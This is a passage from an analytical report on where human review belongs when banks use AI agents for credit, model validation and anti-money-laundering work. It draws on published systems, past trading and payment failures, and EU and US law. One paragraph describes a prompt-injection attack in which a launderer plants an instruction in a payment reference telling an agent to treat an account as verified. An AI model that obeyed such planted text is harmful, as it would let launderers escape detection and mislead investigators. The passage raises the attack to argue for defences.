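After the runs, the researchers went through every output themselves, reran the code and judged the results consistent and accurate. This check could have produced a count of the errors that the expert and the judge had missed, but the paper lists none. The paper also contains an error of its own. It states that 78 per cent of the loans in the default dataset defaulted, but its reported scores are only possible if about 22 per cent of the test loans did.

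### One expert on both sides

Banks separate model builders from validators because people are poor judges of their own decisions. The Discover design appears to give both roles to one person. The paper's main text and diagram show a single expert in charge of both crews, so whoever chose how to fill the missing values also directs the agents that assess the choice. An appendix refers to "the human expert for the model risk management", which may mean a second person, but the paper doesn't say so or discuss the expert's independence.

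Adding a second person would not be enough, because the two crews would probably still miss some of the same errors. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo writes most of the code for both crews, and DeepSeek-R1 powers both judges. The validation judge is a copy of the modelling judge with a background in model risk added.

Another limit is that the agent that rebuilds the model uses the settings the modelling crew passed on, so it can show that the results repeat but not that the method is sound. Okpala and colleagues found that the most popular public solution for the fraud data had rebalanced the classes before separating the training data from the test data, which leaked information between the two and made the scores unreliable. An agent that repeated those steps exactly would have obtained the same scores and reported success.

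The compliance check is weaker still. One agent compares another agent's documentation with a modelling guide that, according to the paper, is also AI-generated. The check can confirm that the document describes the expected stages, but not that they were carried out well.

The stress test exposed a weakness that the modelling crew's own evaluation had missed. But random inputs would make most models perform worse, so the result is little evidence of how this one would cope with an ordinary recession. The paper sets no threshold for failure and doesn't describe the modelling crew being asked to fix the weakness, although supervisors expect "effective challenge" to be able to change the model.

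A bank could fix much of this by giving the validation crew its own expert, who has not seen the first expert's instructions and has the authority to reject the model. Her agents should use a different language model and start from the raw data. She could also build a simple model of her own before reading the documentation, then compare its results with the crew's.

### Editing a finished draft

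Suspicious activity reports need a written account of who did what, when, where and how. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that draft this narrative for an investigator to edit. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit estimates that the last stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes, some of which these agents could save.

The team first gave a language model the raw case data and asked for a narrative. The model did reasonably well on simple cases. But when a case had several subjects and a long transaction history, it invented interactions and transactions, and checking and correcting its drafts took up the time saved.

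The system divides the job among several agents. Suppose a 79-year-old customer has begun sending money to someone she met online. Software first turns the alert, the transactions and the customer's records into structured summaries, and a privacy filter masks her personal details. A classifier then ranks the likely types of crime, here perhaps a romance scam and financial exploitation of an elderly person. A planning agent uses the ranking to decide which specialist agents to run. Each specialist looks for one kind of warning sign, such as unusual payment volumes, risky countries or odd wording in messages. Another agent searches the news and sanctions lists. The narrative agent combines the findings into a draft.

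Before the investigator takes over, a compliance agent checks the draft. It compares amounts, dates, places and identities with the structured data, compares the described risks with the specialists' findings, and looks for the elements the rules require. It also uses a language model to judge whether the narrative is coherent. If it finds a mismatch, it alerts the investigator, who edits the text. The system saves her corrections to use in later drafts.

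These checks are more substantial than the gate in the packaging loan, but the compliance agent still works from data that the software has already structured, so it could miss a payment that the software dropped. The planning agent can also lose information. If the classifier misses that the customer is also passing on money for other people, the planning agent may not run the specialist that would have traced that money. The narrative would then match the findings of every specialist that did run, but the investigator would get a draft with part of the crime missing.

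The memory can also preserve mistakes. The compliance agent compares new drafts with narratives that investigators have already approved, so if an investigator approved a poor explanation, the system may treat it as a good example for later cases.

Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. Narrative completeness averaged 3.52 and efficiency 3.06. Naik and colleagues divide these scores by five and report drafts that are "70% complete" and a time saving of around 61 per cent. Both percentages are based on the investigators' opinions, and nobody timed their work. Dividing by five also inflates the results, because the lowest possible rating becomes 20 per cent. On a scale where the lowest rating is 0 and the highest is 100, completeness is 63 per cent and efficiency 52 per cent.

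The paper likewise credits the agent that looks for suspicious locations with "perfect accuracy" because its ratings averaged 5 out of 5, which shows only that everyone who rated it gave it full marks. The paper doesn't report how many drafts the investigators rated, how many errors the drafts contained, or how many of those errors the investigators corrected. It describes the compliance agent as working in live operation, but doesn't report how often it raised an alarm or how often its alarms were correct. Investigators may edit less carefully when that agent has found nothing wrong, and a bank could test this by planting errors in drafts that the agent had passed.

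### Deciding from a file of evidence

An investigator who edits a narrative starts from someone else's conclusion. Two designs from 2026 are meant to show the reviewer the basis for a conclusion so that she can test it.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system for the first review of anti-money-laundering alerts, when an investigator decides whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each one. For example, an alert might concern a bakery that made four cash deposits just below the threshold for reporting to the authorities. The system gathers the bank's policy on such deposits, the customer's profile, the rule that triggered the alert, the transactions and similar past cases, and each item has an identification number. A language model then recommends a decision and must cite these numbers for each important claim. It must also list the evidence against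 its recommendation and any evidence that is missing.

An automated gate then checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates match them. If either check fails, the model gets a description of the fault and tries again.

The last stage tests whether the model's stated reasons are the ones that matter. The system looks for the smallest plausible change that would reverse the recommendation, called a counterfactual. For example, it checks whether the model would still escalate the bakery if the deposits were well below the threshold. It also removes a piece of evidence the model relied on and runs the case again. If the model gives the same explanation without its main evidence, the explanation probably didn't depend on the evidence it cited.

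The investigator receives a recommendation, a confidence level, an explanation with citations, a list of unknowns, suggested next steps and the conditions that would change the answer. This is a lot to read for a decision she may make many times a day. The conditions could be the most useful part, because she can use them to decide what to look up. But the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment gained nothing from a list of questions written by the model under review, so a bank should not assume that investigators will use the conditions well.

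Torres and colleagues tested the system mainly on synthetic alerts, which other researchers had generated from the confidential records of the Danish bank Spar Nord. They compared it with fixed rules, conventional statistical models and simpler versions of itself.

| | Fixed rules | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With counterfactual checks too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 78% | 60% | 73% | 75% |
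| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 18% | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Citations that exist | – | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that their citations support | – | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Correct response when evidence was removed | – | 39% | 57% | 76% |

For every 100 suspicious alerts, the fixed rules would escalate 78, along with about 355 harmless ones. The full system would escalate 75, along with about 67 harmless ones. An investigator who reads only escalated alerts would have about a third as many to read with the full system, but would miss three more suspicious ones.

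Retrieving the evidence produced most of the improvement, and the counterfactual checks added less. Even in the full system, about one sentence in eight stated facts that were not in the evidence it cited. The investigator therefore still has to open the sources, which is easier to forget when nearly every citation looks sound. It is odd that 2 per cent of citations were to items that don't exist, because a few lines of code can check whether an ID is in the file. Perhaps the system gives up after a few attempts at repair, but the paper doesn't explain this.

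No investigators took part in the test, so the figures measure the quality of the file and not what a person would do with it. The paper doesn't name the language models, so other researchers would struggle to repeat the work. The synthetic data record only whether an alert was suspicious, so the researchers had to create the "monitor" category for borderline cases. They acknowledge this limitation and say the gains might not carry over to a real bank. They recommend running such a system on past alerts inside a bank before letting it influence any decisions.

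*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) applies a similar idea to lending. It presents an academic prototype that leaves the lending decision to a person. The reviewer gets an estimated probability of default, a risk level, the features of the application that raised or lowered the estimate, relevant passages of the lending policy, and some figures about the wider loan portfolio. Agents send each question to the right source, but the sources stay separate, so the policy search cannot alter the probability and the reviewer can see where each statement came from. A fluent credit memo usually hides the source of each statement, because one sentence can combine a calculated ratio with an agent's interpretation.

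Tiwari tested each part separately. The agents sent 43 of 45 questions to the right place. The best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 queries, and the database tool passed all six of its tests. He acknowledges that these tests are small and use a single policy document. He tested the complete package on one applicant and checked only that all the expected items were present.

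The default-prediction model was tested on a much larger set of 56,311 loans from 2018 that it had not seen before. It predicted 65 per cent of them correctly. Predicting that every borrower would repay would have been correct 84 per cent of the time, but would have caught no defaults. The model flagged 22,091 borrowers as likely to default, and about three-quarters of them repaid.

The package the reviewer sees includes a predicted class for each applicant, which is "default" whenever the estimated probability of default is 23 per cent or more. A reviewer who reads the label without the number may think default is likely when the estimate is as low as 23 per cent. The risk levels don't help, because "medium risk" runs from 15 to 30 per cent, so two medium-risk applicants at 22 and 24 per cent would get opposite labels. Reviewers might lend quite differently if they saw only the probability,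 and an inexpensive experiment could test this.

The evidence is also not fully independent, because the input with the most influence on the model was the loan's interest rate, which already reflects the original lender's view of the risk. A bank that is still deciding whether to lend, and at what rate, could mistake its own first impression for confirmation. The data also cover only loans that the lender issued, so the model was not trained on applicants the lender refused.

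### What the builders measured

Gabani's review of operational evidence proposes a minimum checklist for any language model used in fraud work or a similar process: how long a decision takes, what it costs, which outputs trigger which actions, whether the explanations are faithful to the evidence, and how the system behaves under attack. Effects on human reviewers, including their accuracy, workload and overreliance, need to be measured separately. The review discusses only one of the four designs, Co-Investigator AI. The table applies the checklist to all four and adds a last row on the position of the reviewer.

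| Evidence reported | Discover crews | Co-Investigator AI | Alert triage | CredWise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | No | No | No | No |
| Cost per decision | No | No | No | No |
| Threshold for action | No | No | Categories, no values | Yes |
| Faithful explanations | Builders' own re-check | Method only | Yes | In part |
| Resistance to attack | Finished model only | No | No | Database tool only |
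| Reviewers' accuracy | No | No | No | No |
| Another position for the reviewer | No | No | No | No |

All four systems lack most of this evidence, which makes them prototypes by Gabani's standard. They don't necessarily work badly, since companies may well hold better figures than they publish, and the group at Discover used no internal data. But a bank can't use these papers to justify copying a particular arrangement of reviewers.

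Other reports are similar. Only three of the review's 18 sources on fraud and investigation report any evidence from people. One, on a system that investigates card fraud, assessed 500 investigations for the relevance of the evidence and the logic of the conclusions. That is far more thorough than six people's ratings, but it still examines the agents' work, not whether a reviewer would catch their mistakes. For claims that a system helps reviewers, Gabani asks for controlled experiments that compare people's results with and without it.

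The gap on attacks matters particularly in money-laundering work because suspects write some of the evidence. A launderer could use a payment reference to tell the agent to treat the account as already verified, for example, which is known as prompt injection. Gabani cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable, with between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeding. A launderer could try this with every payment, possibly hundreds of times. An investigator who edits the finished narrative might never see the payment reference that changed it, but one who checks what the agents read at an earlier handoff would at least have the text to examine.

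### Drafts, steps and exceptions

Where these designs place human review seems to depend more on the volume of work than on any evidence about errors. Discover's expert directs each step, which took ten approvals for a single model. This is practical because a bank builds far fewer models than it receives alerts, and each model affects many later decisions. It also suits work in which a person has to make technical choices along the way. But directing the work makes the expert one of its authors, so someone else has to do the final review.

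In Co-Investigator AI and DBS's system for credit memos, a person reviews a draft. The work stops for review once per case, and the reviewer is responsible for the whole text. Of the arrangements here, this is the one that requires her to do what people did worst in the experiments, which is to find the flaw in a finished and plausible answer. CredWise instead gives her separate pieces of evidence and leaves her to reach the conclusion. This may keep her more alert, but it also saves her less time, and nobody has measured either effect.

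In the third pattern, the person sees only exceptions. To control costs, Torres and colleagues suggest giving every alert a quick score and running the full process only on those that look risky or ambiguous. Gabani considers such mixed designs the most defensible option for now, with conventional models handling routine cases and language models kept for explanation, escalation and investigation. But the evidence for them is thin. Only three of the 32 sources on fraud and content moderation in the review mainly describe a system that escalates selected cases.

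Reviewing only exceptions saves the most time, but the reviewer learns nothing about the cases she never sees. If a lender used CredWise's threshold to choose which applications people read, they would read 39 per cent, and 35 per cent of the eventual defaults would be among the applications they didn't read. The triage system would fail to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts.

A bank that relies on exceptions therefore has to sample the cases that nobody reviewed, and Torres and colleagues recommend regular sampling by experienced investigators. The samples need to be large. Suppose 500 of 10,000 alerts are suspicious and the triage system performs as well as it did in the test. It would escalate about 700 alerts and leave 125 suspicious ones among the other 9,300. An investigator would have to read about 74 of those to find one that the system missed, and she would have to recognise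 it after reading dozens of harmless alerts.

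## Investigations of failed sign-offs in banks

None of the four systems in the previous section has a count of the errors its reviewers missed. After a large enough loss, investigators with access to emails, screens and witnesses identify some of the errors that reviewers missed. The four cases below date from 2012 to 2022 and did not involve AI agents, so they are evidence only about sign-off. They show what people had in front of them when they approved something wrong, and which other controls worked.

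### Three approvals of one mistake

In August 2020, Citibank was supposed to forward $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It sent them about $900 million instead, which paid off loans that were not due for another three years. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the interest was part of a restructuring of Revlon's debt, and Citibank staff used a program called Flexcube to calculate and send each lender's share.

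The US district court that heard the case described the approval in its February 2021 opinion. Flexcube could make this payment only if staff entered it as a repayment of the whole loan and diverted the principal, the sum still owed, to an account inside the bank. The diversion required three settings. A contractor's employee changed one, a colleague checked his work, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three people believed one setting was enough.

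The checkpoint was in a sensible place, just before an action that the bank could not easily undo. But the approvers were looking at settings, and the settings matched what they all believed to be correct. Flexcube warned that money was about to leave the bank, but this did not help because the interest was supposed to leave and the warning gave no amount.

In the earlier formula for two reviewers, this is the case where the correlation between their misses is 1, so a second or third reviewer with the same belief catches nothing that the first missed. An approver who opened the software manual, which listed all three settings, could have stopped the payment. A few lines of code comparing the amount leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due could also have stopped it, since the payment was more than a hundred times too large.

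Citibank found the error the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A district court let them keep the money, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.

The lesson also applies to agents because it depends on what the approvers had in common. Three agents that run on the same language model could easily make the same error about what a setting does. A human approver could also repeat the mistake if she sees only an agent's description of what it is about to do. Before the bank pays out the packaging loan, she needs to see the payment instruction itself, with the amount and the account number, next to the loan agreement.

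### A warning with 711 lines

Citibank's approvers did not see the wrong total, but a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm approved one even though it was on the screen.

On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) puts the resulting order at $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

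The trader checked the size of the order, but the field they looked at multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed had failed, so the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time. Reading them all would have taken 40 screens, but the trader could override them without scrolling. Most concerned individual stocks. One should have given the value of the whole basket, but it needed the same missing market data, so it showed only that the value could not be found. The failed feed had therefore disabled both the trader's own check and the most useful warning.

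Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader can override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks. These blocks removed 58 of the stock orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final pop-up that showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

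| Control | Who or what acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the basket's value | Trader | Approved |
| List of 711 warnings | Trader | Overrode all the soft warnings |
| Hard blocks on single stocks | Software | Stopped 58 orders, $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | Trader | Approved $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | Software | Stopped 7 orders, $7 billion |
| Controls during trading | Software | Suspended 242 orders, $163 billion |
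| Live monitoring | Two teams | Took no action in time |
| Look at a separate risk system | Trader | Cancelled what was left |

The software stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94 per cent, while the trader's three approvals stopped none of it. Only $1.4 billion of shares were sold, partly because the algorithm was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which left 14 minutes for someone to notice the error and cancel the remaining sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, several European share indices fell briefly, and the two regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

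The FCA does not explain why the trader accepted a figure of $196 billion. The trader had just "confirmed" the size of the order and may no longer have been reading. Habit may also have contributed. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader indicated that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that August that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override the soft warnings. By reviewing past overrides, the firm could have learned that traders were clicking through the pop-up.

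A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have cancelled the order at once. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the firm did not extend it to London until eleven days after the trade. A limit that compared each order with the stock's normal trading volume would also have stopped the whole basket. The firm already used one for orders sent straight to an exchange, but not for those that passed through its algorithms.

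Other limits were too loose. The hard block on a single stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, staff raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5 per cent price movement to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the incident.

People can also loosen a limit without realising they need permission. In another Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum order size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021. They raised it 31 times. Each change needed approval from a risk committee, but the traders didn't know that. A bank that relies on limits to control its agents therefore needs to control who can change those limits.

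The case applies in part to agents. A credit officer who receives forty flags with a memo and one button to accept them all is in much the same position as the trader, and she would be better off with one serious flag on its own. Hard limits are easy to apply and can run on every case, but they catch only gross errors, such as the basket that was thousands of times too large. They would miss the error in the packaging company's debt, which is wrong by a third, because $24 million is an ordinary amount for a company to owe.

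### Warnings that nobody had to act on

The two teams that monitored Citigroup's trading provided human-on-the-loop oversight. The desk that usually watched such orders was short-staffed because of planned leave, so eight minutes before the trade it handed monitoring over to a desk that normally dealt with client orders. That desk received 284 alerts, one for each large order, and did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning other trading desks and reading the newswires to find out why the market was falling.

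The second team used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by opening a different system, which measured the desk's market exposure. They expected a positive position of $1.075 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The comparison worked because the trader already had a figure in mind and the second system did not depend on the field that had misled them.

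Knight Capital, a US trading firm, received warnings before it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. That day, it began using new software for routing orders, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. A disused function on that server started sending orders without stopping. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in its October 2013 order that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails naming the disused function that morning, before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

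No second technician had checked the installation, and no checkpoint came between the emails and the start of trading. Someone assigned to read the emails would have had well over an hour to investigate. A program comparing the code on the eight servers would have found the fault even sooner.

Once trading began, staff made the problem worse by intervening before they knew its cause. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function there as well. In such cases, a monitor needs a simple way to stop everything more than she needs the ability to make repairs.

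Alerts failed in other ways in two earlier incidents at Citigroup. In May 2018, staff handled rejected orders in the sequence they arrived because the monitoring system did not rank them by size or urgency. They resubmitted part of a large purchase before an auction closed but did not see the rejected sale that should have balanced it, and the firm lost $2.7 million. In May 2021, a software bug disabled a check for duplicate orders. The firm had meant to remove only checks it was already making elsewhere. The faulty system generated more than a million orders. The disabled check would have alerted the firm's internal monitors, so the problem went unnoticed until an outside exchange spotted it.

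These lessons apply well to agents, which also produce logs that few people read. The extraction agent in the packaging loan might record that it could not classify one of the company's liabilities. That note helps only if the pipeline stops until a named person has dealt with it, or if someone is required to read such notes before the memo goes to the credit officer. The 2021 incident also shows that when a gate reports no problems, the bank needs other evidence that the gate is still running, such as a planted error that it should catch every day.

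### A risk model approved in a hurry

The three cases so far concern payments, trades and software. The case of JPMorgan's 2012 losses is closer to the work banks now give to agents, because the checkpoint that failed was a review of a model.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up a very large portfolio of credit derivatives. The bank measured the risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. In January 2012, the office was exceeding its VaR limit and wanted to adopt a new VaR model. According to JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, the bank temporarily raised the limit because it expected the new model to give a lower VaR. The Model Review Group approved the model in late January.

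The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. To measure how much a rate had changed, one formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved every result. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8 per cent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 per cent. This made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. Fortune (2013) also mentions an overworked employee in London who pasted the wrong figures into a spreadsheet.

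The bank's own task force, which published its full report in January 2013, found that the reviewers had concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the Chief Investment Office. The method was sound on this point, but the spreadsheet carried it out incorrectly. Reviewers who read only a description of the formula could not have seen the error. Working through one rate change by hand would have exposed it in a few minutes. A longer comparison of the model's predictions with the portfolio's actual losses might have too, but the reviewers asked for only a limited one.

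The reviewers noticed the spreadsheets and described the manual process as "error prone". They approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation. The office never did, and nobody followed up. The task force concluded that the reviewers had probably hurried because of the pressure over the limit, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

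This was therefore a failure of authority as well as detection. The reviewers correctly identified the weak point, but the model still went into use. A condition does not count as "effective challenge" if nobody enforces it. Refusing a model is also harder when the business has already raised a limit in expectation of the model's results.

Traders built the portfolio, and the spreadsheet error made it easier for them to continue by understating the risk. JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion in May 2012, and the total later passed $6 billion.

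A validating agent that starts from the written method and the raw data can rebuild the calculation in minutes and compare its answer with the developers', so a reviewer in a hurry would have less reason to skip that step. If the agent starts from the developers' spreadsheet or code instead, it could repeat their error, as the validation team at Discover may have done. Agents would do little to relieve the pressure on reviewers, and may add to it, because a team that can build a model in a day will expect a quick review.

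### The errors that sign-off stopped

Investigators took up all four cases because a control had failed, so investigations like these can't show how often sign-off works. If the Citigroup trader had clicked "Cancel all" at the first pop-up, the order would have cost nothing and the regulators would have had no trade to investigate.

Suppose one bank's staff make 1,000 serious errors and its approvers catch 990. Another bank's staff make 20 and its approvers catch 10. An investigator who studied only the missed errors would find ten at each bank, although the approvers' hit rates are 99 per cent at the first and 50 per cent at the second.

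The comparison between software and people at Citigroup suffers from the same problem. The software stopped 94 per cent of the order by value and the trader's approvals stopped none of it, but the regulators investigated this order because the trader had approved it. Traders may have cancelled hundreds of wrong orders after seeing the same pop-up in earlier years, but the notices do not give a count.

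Investigations are also more likely to cover errors that are large, sudden and public. A trade of the wrong size becomes obvious within minutes, whereas a bank may never discover that it refused a good borrower or closed a money-laundering alert by mistake. Of the four cases, only JPMorgan's concerns a flawed analysis that looked reasonable, so they provide the least evidence about the kind of error a credit officer faces most often.

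Remedies look easier in hindsight because an investigator can usually name a control that would have stopped the error, without counting the correct work it would also have stopped. A $4 billion limit on a basket probably causes few false alarms, but the new $250 million limit on a single stock may cause more. The FCA does not report how many.

The accounts also differ in reliability. The facts about Citibank came out at a trial, where lawyers could question the people involved. Citigroup and Knight settled, so no court tested the regulators' findings. JPMorgan investigated itself and announced the results in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which acknowledges that regulators and others might see the facts differently. Fortune complained that much of the blame fell on junior staff and on executives who had already left. The bank's judgment of its own controls also warrants some caution.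 According to an SEC order, JPMorgan's quarterly report of May 2012, filed on the day the bank announced the $2 billion loss, stated that its disclosure controls were effective.

A bank can collect some of the missing evidence by recording what its reviewers reject or correct, as well as what they let through. In January 2022, three months before the basket trade, the Prudential Regulation Authority told Citigroup that its assessment of its trading controls had left out a point in the regulator's earlier letter. The point was to use the bank's history of losses and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first.

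## What law and bank supervisors require of human review

The law sets many requirements for human review of a consumer loan in the European Union, but almost none for the packaging loan. Much of what supervisors have published about AI agents is guidance or voluntary advice. A bank that breaks a law can lose in court or pay a fine, while one that departs from guidance may have to explain itself to its supervisor, and in the United States may not have to do even that. Banks face no penalty for ignoring voluntary practices, although supervisors can adopt them later.

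### Creditworthiness under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. One such use is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, as opposed to companies. According to the Act's introductory paragraphs, a credit score can determine whether somebody gets a loan, a home or a telephone contract, and a biased score can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

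The same entry exempts AI that detects financial fraud, with little explanation. One argument for this is that fraud checks protect customers as well as banks and are useful only if they are fast. But a false alarm can block someone's account on the day the rent is due. Banks' money-laundering investigations are not on the high-risk list either.

The packaging loan falls outside the Act's credit rules because the borrower is a company. The rules may still apply if the owner guarantees the loan and an agent assesses whether he could pay, because the agent is then evaluating a natural person. A self-employed electrician who borrows to buy a van is also a natural person.

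A bank probably can't take an extraction agent outside the Act by splitting the work among several agents. The Act allows a provider to treat a listed system as lower-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which might describe an agent that copies figures into a table. But the exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which includes evaluating their economic situation by automated means. It would be hard to argue that a pipeline that ends in a judgment on someone's ability to repay doesn't do this.

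Article 14 requires the provider, the firm that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and notice when it behaves oddly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

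A checkpoint at each handoff could meet these conditions, as could a single sign-off or a manager who watches forty applications with a stop button in reach. Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. It generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, but no similar requirement applies to credit.

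Still, the word "effectively" may matter. If a loan officer gets a summary of the electrician's finances but not the bank statements behind it, she can overrule the system but has no good way of knowing when she should. A supervisor could argue that this isn't effective oversight. The article is unclear on this point, and no court can apply it to credit until the duties begin.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This may be a weak remedy, because in the European Commission's own experiment, warning professionals about the biased model did not make them more sceptical of it.

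The provider has the duty to design for oversight, so a software company may choose the stopping points for a bank whose error rates it has never seen. The bank, as the deployer (the firm that uses the system), must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Before it first uses a credit-scoring system, it must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and describe how it will carry out human oversight. A bank that builds its own pipeline is both provider and deployer.

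These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 moved the date for credit systems to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Banks change their agents often, so this exemption may not last long.

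### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, bears more directly on the timing of review. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank might assume that a signature at the end takes it outside Article 22, because the decision is then no longer solely automated.

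The Court of Justice of the EU weakened that assumption in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and she asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA described its scoring in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

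The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The calculation was plainly automated profiling, and it affected the woman significantly because, as the German court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation under these rules, and it wouldn't have the agency's information about how the score worked.

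The ruling concerned two separate firms, so applying it to agents inside one bank is an argument by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close. Suppose a pipeline calculates what share of an applicant's income would go on debt, and the bank refuses nearly everyone above 40 per cent. An officer signs each refusal. The calculation has in effect determined the outcome before she opens the file, and a colleague who checks the incomes and debts used in it has more influence than she does.

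The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a bank can't tell whether its officers draw strongly on the agents' output by counting how often they agree with it, since the agents may simply be right. European data protection authorities give a more useful test in their guidelines on automated decisions. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. For a credit officer, this would normally mean reading the bank statements and payslips as well as the summary.

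Article 22 permits solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In these cases, human review happens after the decision and only if the person asks for it.

A bank that relied on appeals of this kind would correct some of its unjust refusals but none of its bad loans. An applicant who is refused because an agent counted the same loan twice has good reason to complain, but one who gets a loan because the agent missed a debt, as in the packaging example, does not.

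From 20 November 2026, national laws under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive must give consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person made the final decision. Consumers can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. Even a lender that has people check the work at every handoff will need someone to handle these requests.

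In 2025, the Court of Justice held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles a firm actually applied to their data in an automated assessment. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Agents choose their own steps, so a bank would have to know which ones they took in the applicant's case before anyone could explain the decision.

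### A required check on customers but not on alerts

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, comes closer to specifying where human review must happen. Banks may use AI to reach decisions, but a decision to take on, refuse or drop a customer, or to change how closely the bank checks that customer, needs "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious activity report.

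This puts a person at the point where a mistake harms the customer. The provision does not list the decision to close an alert, though wrongly closing one helps a launderer and may leave little trace. A bank could comply with the provision while letting agents close alerts on their own, though it would still have general duties to detect and report suspicious activity. Investigators would then spend their time on the customers the agents had flagged, but the triage system described earlier failed to flag a quarter of suspicious alerts.

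### The European Banking Authority's preference for several checks

None of these laws requires checks at numerous points along the credit assessment chain. Ruta Merkeviciute, an official at the European Banking Authority, said in an interview that she would like to see such checks, but her view is not binding.

The authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination carry more weight because national supervisors must comply with them or explain why they don't. They also cover loans to companies. For automated credit models, the guidelines call for overrides, escalation procedures and a way to trace inputs and outputs. They leave the lender to decide how many checks to use and where to place them.

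The planted-error experiments give Merkeviciute's advice good support, since a false figure was easiest to spot right after extraction. The support is weaker if a bank follows her advice by giving the same officer more to read, because in the earlier calculation the extra work cancelled nearly all the benefit of the second check. Asking banks for more checks might therefore achieve little if the supervisor doesn't also ask who will do them.

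### American guidance that leaves agents out

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually known by its letter number, SR 26-2, is the main US text on models for banks. It replaced both SR 11-7, which had set supervisors' expectations since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering work. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with unusually complex models.

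Under the footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, a bank's own risk management should determine suitable governance and controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. American banks therefore still have to control their agents, but must work out how themselves.

The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, so it would not cover a debt-to-EBITDA ratio even if an ordinary spreadsheet calculated it. But the error in the packaging memo was in the table that supplied the figures for that ratio.

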